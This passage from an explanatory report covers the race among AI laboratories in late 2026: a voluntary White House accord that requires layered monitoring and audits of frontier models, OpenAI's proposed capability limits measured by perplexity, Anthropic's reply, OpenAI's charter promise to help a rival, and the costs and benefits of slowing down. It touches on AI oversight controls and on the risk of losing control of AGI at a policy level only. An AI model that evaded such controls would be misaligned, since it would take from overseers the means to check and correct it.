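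### What the companies have agreed so far

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk said they supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

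1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although its text acknowledges that governments may later turn the steps into law. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord was described as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

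The accord sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. The accord's audits might still make the race safer by increasing or improving safety work. But in the model, laboratories respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. The companies also don't have to publish the audit results, so an audit might not show a firm whether its rivals were being careful. Even the promise to meet regularly and set safety standards may raise competition-law concerns. Amazon and Microsoft, the largest and third-largest spenders among the hyperscalers, have not signed the accord.

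OpenAI went further two months later, on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

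Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested using perplexity to measure such limits. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely next words. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

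Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity, though useful in research, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by practising. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning instead of slowing down.

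Under Pachocki's plan, each laboratory could adopt the common limits individually, which might reduce the competition-law problem. But Gan's model suggests that voluntary pledges on speed wouldn't hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. If every laboratory did keep to the limits, and the leader had to wait at each one until its safeguards were ready, its rivals could catch up and being first would be worth less. The laboratories would then have less reason to pay for faster training, although they might still need as many data centres to serve customers.

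### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

The promise is now in doubt. The charter containing it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer statement of principles, published that April, omits it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

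The promise would have been hard to enforce even in its original form. The charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or specify who decides whether a project qualifies, and OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case. OpenAI also has $750 billion of computing commitments that it would still have to pay if it stopped competing. Because the promise predates those commitments, it may be a poor guide to what the company would do now.

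### The case against slowing down

Slowing down delays whatever good AGI would do. Suppose safe AGI would permanently raise world output by a tenth, or $10 trillion a year. A one-year delay would then cost about $10 trillion. A disaster that ended all production would cost about $1,200 trillion at the 9% discount rate used earlier. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by a little under 1 percentage point. This calculation leaves out deaths, both those from diseases that AGI would have cured during the delay and the possibly much larger number from a disaster.

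The delay is useful only if people learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. In Gan's model, each month of safety research cuts the remaining danger by about 8%, a rate chosen to match the AI Futures Project's scenario. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong their use of dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them.

An agreement among American firms could also help foreign rivals. Open-weight models, including some from China, have recently trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months. An American pause of a few months might erase that lead, and the 51 extra months under the common rule could leave American laboratories far behind. But some followers catch up by copying the leaders, so they might also slow down if they had less to copy.

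Governments have much the same problem as the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think others aren't doing the same. A RAND model of the race between countries suggests that they will keep having reasons to speed up, though it simplifies the real race. But if whoever built AGI would lose control of it, no country would gain much by being first. Two governments that both believed this would rather hold back together, but each would still need to check whether the other was holding back.
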